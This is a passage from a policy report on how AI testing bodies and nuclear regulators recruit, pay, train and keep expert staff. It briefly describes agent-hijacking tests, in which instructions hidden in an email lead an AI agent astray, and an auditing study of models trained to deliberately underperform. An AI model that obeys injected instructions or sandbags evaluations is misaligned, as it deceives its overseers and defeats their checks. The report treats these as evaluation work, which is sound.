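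None of the AI bodies appears to publish how many candidates it loses at each step of hiring, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Italy's data protection agency tried to hire four AI experts after it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but a dozen candidates dropped out over issues that included pay, according to a 2024 Reuters report carried by Fox News. "So far we have lost," a board member told Reuters. Candidates for the AI Office have also taken other jobs while they waited, as described above. Pay was low and hiring was slow in both places, and finding out which mattered more would require asking the people who left.

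### Ways round the ordinary rules

Direct-hire authority lets a US agency skip one hiring step, the competitive ranking of applicants. An agency can use it only for approved occupations, usually those with a shortage of candidates. For the CAISI vacancy of February 2026, NIST sent every applicant who met the minimum requirements to the hiring manager, who could choose any of them. Military veterans did not receive their usual preference.

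CAISI has used direct hire widely. NIST cited a "severe shortage of candidates" when it advertised for the Frontier Assessment team, and used the same wording in vacancies for applied systems, agent security, cyber, partnerships and biological AI models. These vacancies cover the work of all six of the centre's teams and include one for a social scientist to manage relations with AI companies. They don't show how many people CAISI appointed or how quickly. Direct hire shortens the hiring process, but it has no effect while all six teams have stopped hiring, and it doesn't change the salary, the drug test or the financial disclosure.

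Fixed-term posts are easier to create because the government takes on no permanent commitment. CAISSI can extend the February appointment for up to four years without another competition. The AI Office's new recruits will start on one-year contracts that it can extend to six years in total. Even if everyone stayed for the full term, a quarter of the staff would leave each year under a four-year limit and a sixth under a six-year one, assuming start dates were evenly spread. The AI Office would need about seven recruits a year to keep 40 such posts filled. If it hires all 40 during 2027, though, those who stay will reach the limit around 2033, and the office could lose much of its enforcement experience within a year unless it finds them other posts.

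Governments can also pay more. A special salary rate raises pay for a whole occupation that is hard to recruit, usually in a particular place. A retention bonus normally goes to an employee who might otherwise leave. Bonuses cost less if managers can tell who is about to leave, because a special rate also goes to everyone who would have stayed anyway. But bonuses may reward people for threatening to resign.

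UK AISI instead pays a technical allowance on top of the civil service salary. At the highest level in its 2026 biology advertisement, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The allowance lets the institute roughly double a specialist's pay without moving the person to a more senior management grade. But the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base salary. At the highest level, it comes to about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the total.

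Nuclear regulators have some freedom over pay. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is a public body outside the civil service and has more control over what it pays. In the United States, the ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC new powers over pay, but the agency had only months to start using them before the hiring freeze of 2025. The NRC's poor hiring figures since then are not evidence that the pay powers failed, because the freeze stopped managers from advertising posts.

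### Special pay after Deepwater Horizon

The offshore oil industry is the closest match to AI, because the regulator and the companies it regulates compete for the same scarce engineers. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. The US government then used special pay and other incentives to recruit and keep petroleum engineers and inspectors. GAO later reported on vacancies and attrition among these specialists, and criticised the government for not evaluating whether the incentives worked.

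That last finding is the most useful for other regulators, since the government spent the money and learned little about what it achieved. A fair test would compare engineers who got the extra pay with similar staff who did not, over the same years. Comparing exit rates before and after the pay rise would not have been enough, because oil prices collapsed between 2014 and early 2016 and companies cut jobs, so government engineers had fewer jobs to move to whatever they earned.

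Such a test matters because extra pay can reduce departures and still not be worth the money. Suppose an agency pays each of its 100 engineers an extra $20,000 a year, and the exit rate falls from 15 to 10 per cent. The agency has spent $2 million to keep five people, or $400,000 each. That might be worthwhile if replacements take two years to hire and train. If the exit rate falls by only one percentage point, the agency has spent $2 million to keep one person, and would do better to spend the money on something else.

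### What the AI jobs pay

CAISI offered between $121,785 and $197,200 for its Frontier Assessment post in February 2026. UK AISI, in an advertisement with a deadline of 6 September 2026, said most offers would be between £65,000 and £145,000, or about $86,000 to $193,000 at the exchange rate used earlier. It also makes a pension contribution on top of salary. Neither employer can offer shares.

The closest private-sector match is Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, an undated advertisement for someone to build and run tests of the company's models. The base salary is $300,000 to $405,000, plus equity. The bottom of that range is about 1.5 times the top of CAISSI's, and the midpoint is 2.2 times CAISSI's midpoint. The job involves leading the design of Anthropic's whole testing platform, so it may be more senior than some CAISSI posts, but CAISSI's range also covers people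 who lead technical teams.

The gap is wider in London. An undated Anthropic research advertisement lists a salary of £250,000 to £270,000 before equity, and Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a copy of another undated Anthropic advertisement, lists £260,000 to £370,000. The lowest of these salaries is 72 per cent above the maximum UK AISI offers for its biology post.

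The most recent comparison of AI Office pay is by Gardhouse and colleagues, who used the Commission's 2024 pay scales. They put base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, though the current scales may be somewhat higher. They found that METR pays $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles, and that senior experts in the European offices of leading AI companies earn $241,000 to $422,000 before equity.

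| Employer and work | Date | Base pay | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, evaluating new models | February 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 | None |
| UK AISI, biological models | September 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000, including allowance | None |
| AI Office, senior technical roles | 2024 pay scales | $52,000 to $109,000 | None |
| METR, technical roles | Published 2026 | $200,000 to $340,000 | None |
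| Anthropic, model evaluations, US | Undated | $300,000 to $405,000 | On top |
| Anthropic, research, paid in pounds | Undated | £250,000 to £270,000 | On top |

Gross salaries make the AI Office's pay look less competitive than it is, because its staff pay little tax. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (December 2024) listed monthly pay of about €4,100 to €8,600 for lawyers and policy officers, with "limited taxes". An engineer in London or San Francisco keeps a smaller share of a larger salary. Low tax doesn't close a gap of this size, though, and it doesn't help the AI Office compete with companies that offer staff shares that may rise in value.

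Governments can lose AI experts to non-profits as well as to companies that hope to make a fortune from AI. METR, a non-profit, does much the same work as the government testers, but the bottom of its salary range is slightly above the top of CAISI's. An expert who wants to spend a career checking AI models in the public interest can therefore earn considerably more outside government.

### What else draws people

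UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff at these salaries, so some capable people accept less than they could earn elsewhere. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Reuters in 2024 that staff wanted "more than a high salary" and joined for the mission. Hogarth was responsible for recruiting them, so he had an incentive to say this. The hiring record partly supports him, but it doesn't include the people who turned the institute down.

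Mission also gives governments only a limited advantage in recruitment, because competing employers offer it too. Anthropic tells applicants that their work will help to build safe AI, and METR can make a similar appeal. Access is a more distinctive advantage, because UK AISI's researchers see unreleased models from several developers. An evaluator at Anthropic can study Anthropic's models in more depth, and during training, but is unlikely to get the same access to a competitor's models. A researcher who wants to compare how different companies' safeguards fail may therefore prefer the lower-paid government job.

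Government researchers can also present their findings directly to policymakers. The British institute advertises direct contact with the prime minister's office and work with the prime minister's AI adviser. It also offers five days a year for learning, money for conferences and freedom from having to ship a product. CAISI offers US citizens in-person work in Washington or San Francisco, whereas Anthropic sponsors visas and, when it advertised, expected most staff to be in the office only a quarter of the time.

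The few known moves between employers have more than one possible explanation. The people who left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025 might have wanted better pay, a larger technical team or access to unreleased models. A government could find out which reasons matter to candidates by asking everyone who declines an offer why they did so and what salary they accepted instead, then publishing the totals. This would cost almost nothing compared with the salaries.

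Until someone collects those figures, the safest reading is that recruitment depends on both pay and purpose. A researcher might give up half their market salary to do work they can't do elsewhere, but few would do so for a job in which they wait months to start, can't publish, and mostly read material selected by a company.

### Appropriations and fees

The three AI bodies rely on public budgets. Under an annual appropriation, the legislature decides each year how much an agency may spend, and the regulated companies pay nothing directly. This keeps the agency independent of the companies but makes it risky to promise anyone a career. Applicants for the AI Office's 2027 posts could pass every test and still not be hired if budget negotiations eliminate the posts.

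A regulator can instead charge the companies it oversees. The NRC gets about 93 per cent of its fiscal 2026 budget ($929 million of $1,001 million) from fee-based funds. It bills applicants for the hours its staff spend reviewing their requests and charges existing licence holders an annual fee, which covers most of the rest.

Service fees are charged by the hour, so a growing workload brings in money for staff. For example, a reviewer who bills 1,500 hours a year at $300 an hour would bring in $450,000, enough to cover a salary, benefits and a share of the agency's other costs. If the applicant withdraws halfway through the year, the agency loses half that income but still has to pay the reviewer. It must then find other work to bill, raise the money from other licence holders, or cut the post. The NRC faced the same choice on a larger scale when the reactor boom it expected did not happen.

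Staffing also affects fee income, because an agency with fewer reviewers has fewer hours to bill. The NRC billed $213.4 million in service fees in fiscal 2025, and $126.0 million in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. At that pace it would bill about $168 million for the year, a fall of 21 per cent. A government shutdown in October and November 2025 explains some of the fall, and the loss of several hundred staff may explain more.

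That shutdown also showed a limit of fee funding. Companies pay for nearly all of the NRC's work, but Congress still has to approve the spending. When approval lapsed on 1 October 2025, normal work stopped, and the agency failed to complete some of the year's planned reactor inspections. Fees can protect a regulator from arguments about whether taxpayers should pay for it, but they prevent a shutdown only if the law also lets the regulator spend them without a new vote.

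Fees also come too late to cover the training of new staff. An agency can bill an applicant only once there is an application to work on, yet NRC trainees take nearly two years to recruit and train. In fiscal 2026 the NRC had $19.7 million for advanced reactors outside its fee-based funds, so existing plant owners did not have to pay for the agency to prepare for their future competitors. An AI regulator would need similar funding, because a team hired after a developer submits its model would not be ready until long after the model's release.

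On 1 October 2026, the NRC put fixed caps on service fees for requests that require a formal safety evaluation, as Executive Order 14300 had directed. Before that, an applicant paid for every extra hour of review. If a cap covered 10,000 hours at $300 an hour and the review took 12,000, the applicant would not pay the $600,000 cost of the last 2,000 hours. The NRC could pass that cost to others, absorb it or end the review sooner.

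Supporters of the caps want that pressure, because an agency that bills by the hour has little financial reason to finish quickly and a company can't plan without knowing the final price. The NRC describes the caps as a way to make costs predictable and encourage efficiency. A review of a familiar design should fit under the cap, but one that involves a new coolant or a surprising test result may need the extra 2,000 hours most. The risk is that a manager who has to find $600,000 elsewhere will feel some pressure to decide that the surprise doesn't matter. The caps are only two months old, so there is no useful evidence yet of which effect is stronger.

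The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992. The fees help pay for reviewers, and in return the agency works to agreed deadlines. As with reactors, fee income rises with the workload. The arrangement appeals to both sides, since a drug company can lose far more from a late approval than it pays in fees.

Critics of industry funding worry that, even without bribery, an agency will come to treat companies as its customers. If reviewers know that industry money pays their colleagues' salaries, and their managers have promised the industry faster work, they may start to see asking a company for another trial as poor service. These critics think the public should pay for decisions made on its behalf.

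Defenders of fees reply that a regulator without enough reviewers is even more dependent on the companies, because it has to accept their claims without checking them. Fees also give industry a reason to defend the agency's staff, as device makers did after the FDA dismissals of February 2025. The device makers wanted fast approvals and may not have cared about thorough ones, but the same staff were needed for both.

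A company has more leverage over a body it funds if it can stop paying. A drug maker can't sell a new medicine in the United States without the FDA's approval, so it can't punish a strict reviewer by withholding the fee. Developers deal with CAISI and UK AISI voluntarily. If five developers each supplied a fifth of a testing body's income, any one of them could threaten to cut that income by 20 per cent by withdrawing after a bad result. A levy set by law and owed whatever the tests found would remove that threat, though companies could still lobby for a lower rate.

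### What a 100-person team costs

Salaries determine much of the cost, whoever pays. Suppose an American team of 100 people tests AI models, with 70 technical staff and 30 managers, lawyers and support staff. The calculation covers three cases, in which technical staff earn the midpoint of the salary range at CAISI, METR or Anthropic. It assumes that the other 30 earn an average of $120,000 in every case, that benefits add 30 per cent to pay, and that offices and equipment cost $30,000 a person. It also assumes that computing costs $10 million a year, which is a guess and could easily be too low.

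| Yearly cost | CAISSI pay | METR pay | Anthropic base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average technical salary | $159,500 | $270,000 | $352,500 |
| Pay for 70 technical staff | $11.2m | $18.9m | $24.7m |
| Pay for 30 other staff | $3.6m | $3.6m | $3.6m |
| Benefits | $4.4m | $6.8m | $8.5m |
| Offices and equipment | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Computing | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| Total | $32.2m | $42.3m | $49.8m |

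Paying Anthropic's base salaries would add about $17.6 million a year, or 55 per cent, but still would not match Anthropic's offer, which includes equity. If the equity were worth half of base salary, a government would spend another $12.3 million to replace it with cash, bringing the total to about $62 million. The value of shares in a private company is uncertain, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

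Lower turnover alone would not justify the extra money. If market pay cut the exit rate of technical staff from 18 to 10 per cent, the team would lose five or six fewer people a year, at a cost of about $3.1 million for each departure prevented. The case for market pay therefore depends on the people it attracts, who might find a dangerous flaw that a lower-paid team would miss.

A government could raise pay for only its ten scarcest specialists. Moving them from the CAISSI average to the Anthropic average would cost about $2.5 million a year, including benefits. Their colleagues might resent it, and a manager would have to decide who counts as scarce and probably revisit that decision every year as the technology changes. But the increase is a quarter of the assumed computing bill, and a testing team can't make much use of computers if it can't recruit people who know what to run on them.

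## Training, qualification and keeping knowledge inside the agency

Specialists who know a technology well may never have judged another company's safety claims. The agency has to teach them how, and it has to retain enough of their knowledge to continue the work after they leave. Nuclear regulators have detailed procedures for both, but little evidence of how well the procedures work.

### The IAEA method

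Under the IAEA's general safety requirements, a regulator must plan how many staff it needs and what they must know and be able to do. It must also analyse those needs before it designs its training. The IAEA's *Managing Regulatory Body Competence* (2013) explains how to do the analysis.

Managers first list the agency's tasks, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. For each task, they write down the required competences and the level required, which can be basic, medium for routine cases or high for difficult ones. Competences combine knowledge, skills and attitudes, and fall into four groups: the law and the agency's own rules, technical disciplines, regulatory practice such as reviewing and inspecting, and personal skills such as communication.

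Staff rate their own skills, and their managers add an assessment. A gap is anything the tasks require that the staff cannot do. Managers rank the gaps by importance to safety and close each one by training someone, moving a colleague from another team, recruiting, or buying outside help.

Moving a colleague from another office is often the quickest way to fill a gap in expertise. When the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan applied to restart it after beginning to decommission it, NRC staff from other regions and headquarters carried out about half of the inspections there. Contractors can also help, but the IAEA expects a regulator to remain a "knowledgeable customer" that can specify the work, supervise it and check the result, so the agency still needs staff who understand the subject.

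The guidance is expert opinion, informed by a questionnaire that 20 regulators answered. It organises the problem sensibly but includes no evidence that regulators who follow it make better decisions.

### Judging one claim about an AI model

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot materially help someone break into a computer network. Reviewers must establish which attackers the developer has in mind and what those attackers could already do without the model. They must then decide whether the developer's tests would have detected such help, run some tests of their own, and write a judgement that explains the remaining doubt. The table applies the IAEA method to an imaginary team of six reviewers.

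| Group | What the task requires | What the team lacks | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and agency rules | Knowing what the agency may ask for and what it must keep secret (basic) | Nothing serious | A short course |
| Technical disciplines | Network attacks, statistics, and getting the best performance out of a model (high) | Only one person knows network attacks well | Recruit a second, and use a contractor until they arrive |
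| Regulatory practice | Sampling evidence, spotting omissions and asking for more (high) | Four reviewers came from AI companies and have never done it | Supervised work with an experienced reviewer |
| Personal skills | Holding to a question when the developer objects, and explaining doubt to ministers (medium) | Uneven | Practice and mentoring |

Statistics alone can change a reviewer's conclusion about a test. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of its break-in attempts would fail 20 independent attempts in a row about 36 per cent of the time, so a report from the developer that its model failed all 20 attempts wouldn't show that the model can't break in. An attacker who could make 100 attempts with that model would have a more than 99 per cent chance of getting in at least once. A reviewer needs to know enough statistics to ask for more attempts, and enough about attacks to judge whether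 a real attacker could make 100 attempts without being noticed.

Self-assessment is the weakest part of the method here. A reviewer who has never seen a model perform below its ability may report, sincerely but wrongly, that they can judge a failed test. A short practical exercise would test this skill better than a questionnaire. The agency would also have to repeat the analysis often. The IAEA lists technological development among the changes that should prompt managers to review their analysis, which for an AI agency could mean after every major model release.

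### From first day to qualified inspector

NRC inspectors begin training on the day they start work. The NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) uses four groups of competence that closely match the IAEA's. Each trainee has a journal that lists private study, courses, knowledge checks and fieldwork, and someone signs off each item. The journal for trainees who will inspect plant operations, *Reactor Operations Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2023), starts with required courses, then moves to private study of the federal regulations and of technical specifications, the operating limits in a plant's licence.

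Trainees also practise on simulated control rooms at the agency's training centre in Tennessee. An instructor can make a valve stick or an instrument give a misleading reading, as happened at Three Mile Island, and trainees see how the plant and its operators respond. In June 2025, the agency was completing tests of a new simulator that shows the controls on screens, for use in courses from 2026. Trainees finish by answering questions from an examination board or completing practical exercises.

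The NRC changed this route in June 2025 for *resident inspectors*, who work full-time at a plant. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) divides their training into Fundamental, Basic and Apprentice phases. Trainees who pass a site readiness assessment after the Basic phase go to a plant as apprentices, where they may do basic inspection tasks on their own while they learn the rest. Trainees advance by showing that they can do the work. The detailed rules from the NRC (2025) make most formal courses optional, but a supervisor who notices a gap can still send a trainee on one.

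A pilot of this approach cut the time to basic qualification by 24 per cent, or about 1.7 months. That implies a fall from roughly seven months to five and a half, with the apprentice phase still to come. Jeff Griffis, who runs one of the NRC's training branches, attributed the reduction to more time in plants and on the job.

 

The pilot measured speed, but NRC officials reported no measure of quality, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether inspectors who qualify this way find as many problems as their predecessors. The agency could test this with its existing resources by giving inspectors from both routes a simulator exercise with the same planted faults and counting how many each group finds.

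Other changes reduce the time staff spend on coursework. By June 2025, the NRC had added exams that let staff test out of 23 online courses. An engineer who already knows power plants can pass a two-hour exam instead of taking the 72-hour Power Plant Engineering course. This seems low-risk for experienced people, particularly because they still have to complete the final board or practical exercise. Managers can also waive requirements for recruits who have done equivalent work elsewhere.

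Training for inspectors who examine pipes, welds and pressure vessels often takes years. One of the NRC's regions proposed splitting the training into two tiers, so that an inspector could qualify to check ordinary welds without first learning to assess steam generator tubes. The agency would get useful inspectors sooner, but it would have to make sure enough of them go on to the harder tier.

Qualified NRC inspectors take refresher training to keep their status. Under a 2023 rule, the agency normally applies new post-qualification training requirements only to people who qualify after it adds them, though it encourages earlier inspectors to consider the extra courses. That is reasonable when plants change slowly, but an AI agency with the same rule would soon have senior staff who had never trained on the systems they were judging.

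### The apprenticeship network

Graduates can join the NRC through the Nuclear Regulator Apprenticeship Network, an 18-month entry programme. Apprentices work in three posts before they settle in one. The NRC planned for the 2026 class to arrive in July and start the first apprenticeship on 5 October, so their training would end in early 2028.

NRC apprentices rotate through several parts of the agency and then specialise, unlike the Japanese officials who kept changing jobs before Fukushima. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) recommends expanding the apprenticeship network. Its recommendations draw on a workshop and interviews with former NRC commissioners, managers and staff, some of whom thought that rotations, technical training and mentoring had helped early-career employees. These are informed opinions, but they don't show how apprentices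 compare with people who joined the agency in other ways.

### What remains when someone leaves

The most direct way to pass on knowledge is for the successor to work beside the person who is leaving, but this is hard to arrange. Someone who resigns with two weeks' notice will be gone long before the agency can hire a replacement. Agencies get more warning of retirements, and a four-month overlap for an employee who costs $180,000 a year would cost $60,000. The NRC knew months ahead who would leave under the 2025 resignation scheme, but because of the hiring freeze, few of them would have a successor to teach.

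Golder, the NRC's personnel chief, told the commissioners in June 2025 that staff should pass on knowledge throughout their careers, not only at the end. This protects the agency against sudden departures, but it takes time from people who also have applications to review. The NRC has started to record the hours staff spend on training and knowledge transfer, so managers can at least budget for them.

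A reviewer's written reasons remain available after any overlap with their successor ends. The successor learns very little from a file that records only that the reviewer accepted a test result. If the file also records which alternative explanations the reviewer considered and what would have changed their mind, the successor can tell whether the same decision makes sense for a new design.

More written guidance doesn't necessarily help, though. Lutz and Cole found that NRC staff had plenty of guidance, but it was badly organised and staff were too busy to search it. Participants in their workshop also thought that staff relied too much on guidance and too little on engineering judgement. They suggested sharing memos on good practice and examples of well-written regulatory documents. Most of the participants had held senior posts, which may have influenced their view of staff. Of the 26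 former posts that Lutz and Cole list, five were commissioner posts and only one was an engineer's.

Skills registers help managers find employees with the right expertise, but only while those employees still work at the agency. On 26 May 2026, the NRC launched its Talent Profile, which shows supervisors each employee's past jobs, qualifications, specialties, education, accomplishments and career goals. Entries can be hard to compile. A year before the launch, much of the information on specialties was in résumés and job descriptions, in a form the software couldn't use. The NRC also postponed the related workforce planning tools from May to the end of December 2026. If a register shows that only one employee understands graphite, a manager still has to act before that employee retires.

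Formal dissent preserves knowledge that official decisions tend to leave out. An NRC employee who disagrees with a draft decision can refuse to concur and record why. Employees can also challenge an established position by filing a *differing professional opinion*, which a panel then examines. In 2013, Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this process to argue that new information about nearby faults put the plant outside the terms of its licence. The agency rejected his argument in 2014, but anyone who reviews the plant's earthquake safety can read both sides.

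Former officials at the workshop valued these routes but thought that disputes took too long. They wanted the effort spent on a dispute to match the safety significance of the issue, and they wanted ways to settle minor disagreements early. This is difficult because people in such disputes often disagree about how significant the issue is.

The NRC doesn't seem to have evaluated any of these methods by checking whether successors made better decisions. It mostly publishes measures of time, such as how long hiring and qualification take. Overlap would be the easiest of the four methods to study, because only some successors overlap with their predecessors.

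### Learning by running tests

Courses teach what is already understood well enough to explain, but reviewers also have to judge new results. Reviewers who run tests themselves learn how easily a small change in the set-up can alter the outcome. They also see the failed attempts that never reach a final report, which makes it easier to suspect that a company has left some out.

Congress gave the NRC its own research office when it created the agency. In the early 2010s, the office paid a laboratory at Studsvik in Sweden to heat used fuel rods to simulate a loss of cooling water. Fuel that had spent a long time in a reactor broke into fragments, and some of it escaped when the rods burst. The industry now wants to keep fuel in reactors longer. In April 2026, the NRC finished reviewing several reports on this problem from the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research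 body. The NRC's reviewers had independent results to compare with the industry's analysis.

The laboratory did the hands-on work, so NRC staff mainly gained experience in choosing tests and interpreting the results. Research staff can take that experience into other jobs. Mirela Gavrilas worked in the research office and in reactor licensing before she became the agency's most senior manager, a post she left in 2025.

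AI testing bodies can do more of the work themselves than nuclear regulators can, because they need computers and access to models rather than a laboratory that handles radioactive fuel. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, described tests of *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The strongest attack in an existing public test succeeded 11 per cent of the time against an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time. An official trained only on the public test would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

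UK AISI built its own software for testing models, called Inspect, and released it to the public in 2024. Outsiders can find mistakes in it, and recruits may arrive already knowing how to use it. In the United States, NIST announced a more private platform in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it grades models in selected areas with exclusive data. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training models on them, but also prevents outsiders from checking them. At both agencies, the staff who write new tests have to keep learning what the newest models can do, because old tests soon become too easy.

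Nobody seems to have compared reviewers who do research with similar reviewers who take courses, so the case for research rests on examples like these. Research also competes with urgent work. The NRC expects employees to assign 80 per cent of their time to work that has a definable output and that managers can actively manage. Caroline Carusone, who presented the policy in 2025, gave the example of a licensing reviewer who spends hours on "tangential activities". Some of those hours are probably wasted, but repeating an old experiment out of curiosity could look just as tangential.

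### A proposed simulator for AI reviewers

AI testing bodies don't appear to have a public qualification route like the NRC's. One proposal, untested in this form, is to build a simulator from models and documents whose flaws the examiners already know. The agency would train some models to hide a skill and leave others unaltered. Each would come with a realistic file from an imaginary developer, and some files would omit bad results. Trainees would decide which claims the evidence supported.

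Suppose the final exam contained 20 planted flaws and the pass mark was 16. If the chance of finding each flaw were independent of the others, a reviewer who usually found 90 per cent of such flaws would pass about 96 per cent of the time, while one who usually found 60 per cent would pass about 5 per cent of the time. The exam would also need some files without flaws, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything would get full marks.

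Reviewers would requalify every six months on cases that colleagues had built since the last exam. With the one-year half-life assumed earlier, a reviewer who learned nothing new would lose 29 per cent of their fast-ageing knowledge between exams. Two five-day exams would take about 5 per cent of a working year. Each qualification would cover one kind of system, so a reviewer qualified on chatbots would need another exam before judging agents.

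UK AISI researchers and their colleagues tried something similar in a research study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team tried to identify which ones but could not do so reliably. This suggests that the exercise would be realistic, but also that everyone could fail an exam that demanded more than current methods allow. Examiners would have to base the pass mark on what good reviewers can achieve. They would also have to bring in outsiders to write some cases, because an agency's own staff would plant only the flaws they could imagine.

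### AI tools and missing specialists

Some nuclear officials hope AI can do some of the work they lack staff for. The best-known demonstration so far was of work that applicants do. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, had converted a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into parts of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. The tool also listed information the application still needed.

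An expert then checked the result for accuracy, omissions and consistency, and judged it to be of high quality. The department's announcement doesn't give an error rate or say how long the check took. The project team was still developing a scoring system for the tool's performance. The saving could be large even after a careful check, but the published figures don't show how much of the four to six weeks remains.

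*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes that AI agents handle the NRC's exchanges with applicants when they involve no issue that would block approval. Harder questions would still go through a formal request. Argonne National Laboratory, where Dave manages a research group, analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews and found that 95 per cent of exchanges involved no such issue. Dave estimates that the proposal would cut time by 65 per cent and labour by up to 77 per cent.

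Those are the project's own estimates, and they don't measure whether the agents would miss a safety problem. An exchange is also easier to call harmless after a reviewer has read the answer, since a question about a pump may be routine or may reveal that the applicant used the wrong data. Junior reviewers also learn what a normal answer looks like by handling routine questions. If agents handled 95 per cent of the exchanges, in ten years the NRC might have fewer people able to handle the rest.

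The NRC's chief AI officer has explained that the agency wants to use AI to help newer employees search its decades of records. Lutz and Cole recommend similar tools to organise guidance on using risk analysis. Searching is a comparatively safe use of AI because reviewers can check the results against the original documents. The agency doesn't appear to have published any measurement of whether these tools help reviewers find more problems.

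In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, safety specialists Guerra and Khlaaf object to any use of AI to write licensing documents. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety, explore the trade-offs in its design and explain why it is safe. On this view, people who generate the document in a day skip that reasoning. They also warn that a tiny error can have serious consequences later, and that the tools could expose sensitive nuclear information.

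Their conclusion that AI can't support these aims seems too strong. A tool that lists missing information gives engineers more to think about, and people make mistakes in long documents too. But they identify a real problem with using AI to replace specialists. If 99.5 per cent of the 2,000 factual statements in a 208-page document were correct, ten would still be wrong. Someone would have to recognise those ten among 1,990 true statements, and most of the errors would look plausible.

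Some checks need less expertise than the original work. A generalist can confirm that a quoted regulation exists, and an engineer can rerun a calculation, but neither can easily notice that a document leaves out a way for graphite to crack. AI could save an agency's only graphite specialist hours of searching and drafting, but an agency without one would still need to find a specialist to check the AI's answer before relying on it.

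An AI regulator would also face a conflict of interest if it used a developer's model to examine that developer's claims. It could use a competitor's model instead, but models trained on similar data may share blind spots. Nuclear engineers faced the same common-cause problem when they installed identical software in every safety channel. The agency would need staff who could test AI models for shared blind spots.

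## Borrowing experts from outside the agency

An agency whose staff cannot assess reactor graphite, or a new AI model's ability to break into networks, can borrow an expert from a laboratory, a university, an audit firm or even the company under review. The agency still needs some knowledge of its own, and how much depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who employs the expert | Who decides | What the agency must still know |
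|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific support | A laboratory, institute or university | The agency | What to ask, and whether the answer fits the case |
| Secondment or reserve | The home employer, or the agency for a fixed time | The agency | Its law, its procedures and its past decisions |
| Delegation | Often the manufacturer | The manufacturer's staff on some items, the agency on the rest | Which items are too risky to hand over |
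| Private evaluation | An audit firm or non-profit | The evaluator reports, and a company or agency acts | Whether the evaluator chose good tests |

### Laboratories and standing committees

A *technical support organisation* is a standing body of scientists and engineers that analyses safety for a regulator but leaves the decisions to it. The US national laboratories do much of this work for the NRC. The Energy Department owns them, contractors run most of them and employ the scientists, and the NRC pays for the analyses it wants. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, develops MELCOR, a program the NRC uses to simulate a melting reactor core. The NRC would waste money by building its own version of every laboratory it needs for only a few weeks a year.

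The laboratories also work for reactor developers, and the Energy Department promotes nuclear power. One scientist may be testing a company's fuel while a colleague reviews the company's claims about that fuel for the NRC. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to check for such conflicts before it awards a contract, but in a small specialty only one laboratory may have the right equipment.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives the NRC a second opinion. The commissioners appoint its members, at most 15 part-time experts, for four-year terms. The members examine the staff's review of an application and write to the commissioners, who decide. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission disregarded the committee's warning about Fermi 1. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and making its reports on licence applications public. The commissioners can still reject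 the committee's advice, but outsiders can now see when they do.

In 2020, the committee raised a problem with a small reactor designed by NuScale. The cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind. After some accidents, the steam could condense outside the core into water with almost no boron, which could then flow in and restart the reaction. NuScale changed the design to improve the mixing, but the committee still wanted the NRC to study the problem further before anyone ran the reactor.

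Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum and limit its licensing reviews to novel or noteworthy issues. Skipping the review makes sense for a design the NRC has approved several times. But if NRC staff decide what counts as novel, they will be choosing which of their own judgements get a second opinion.

The EU's AI Act creates a similar body for general-purpose models. The European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission then decides what to do. The panel also has to persuade the Commission to request any documents it needs from a developer, so a well-founded alert could stall if nobody in the AI Office's small safety unit has time to follow it up. The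 independence rule also excludes the people who know the newest models best. The panel is too new to have a record like the American committee's.

### France merges its experts with its regulator

In France, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) used to make the decisions, while a separate organisation, the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), did research and reviewed technical files for it. According to NEI Magazine, IRSN had 1,725 employees at the end of 2021 and spent 39.1 per cent of its €272 million budget on research. IRSN published its opinions, so anyone could see when ASN had decided differently.

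In February 2023, as it prepared to build new reactors, the government announced that it would merge the two. It said a single centre would strengthen the independence of nuclear oversight and bring research teams together. Public Sénat's *Sûreté nucléaire* reports that the government dropped the plan during that year's conflict over pensions and that parliament's science office revived it in July. Parliament passed the law in May 2024, and the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR) opened on 1 January 2025 (ASNR, 2025). According to an Assemblée nationale committee record, the merger combined 1,600 employees from the institute with 500 civil servants from the old regulator.

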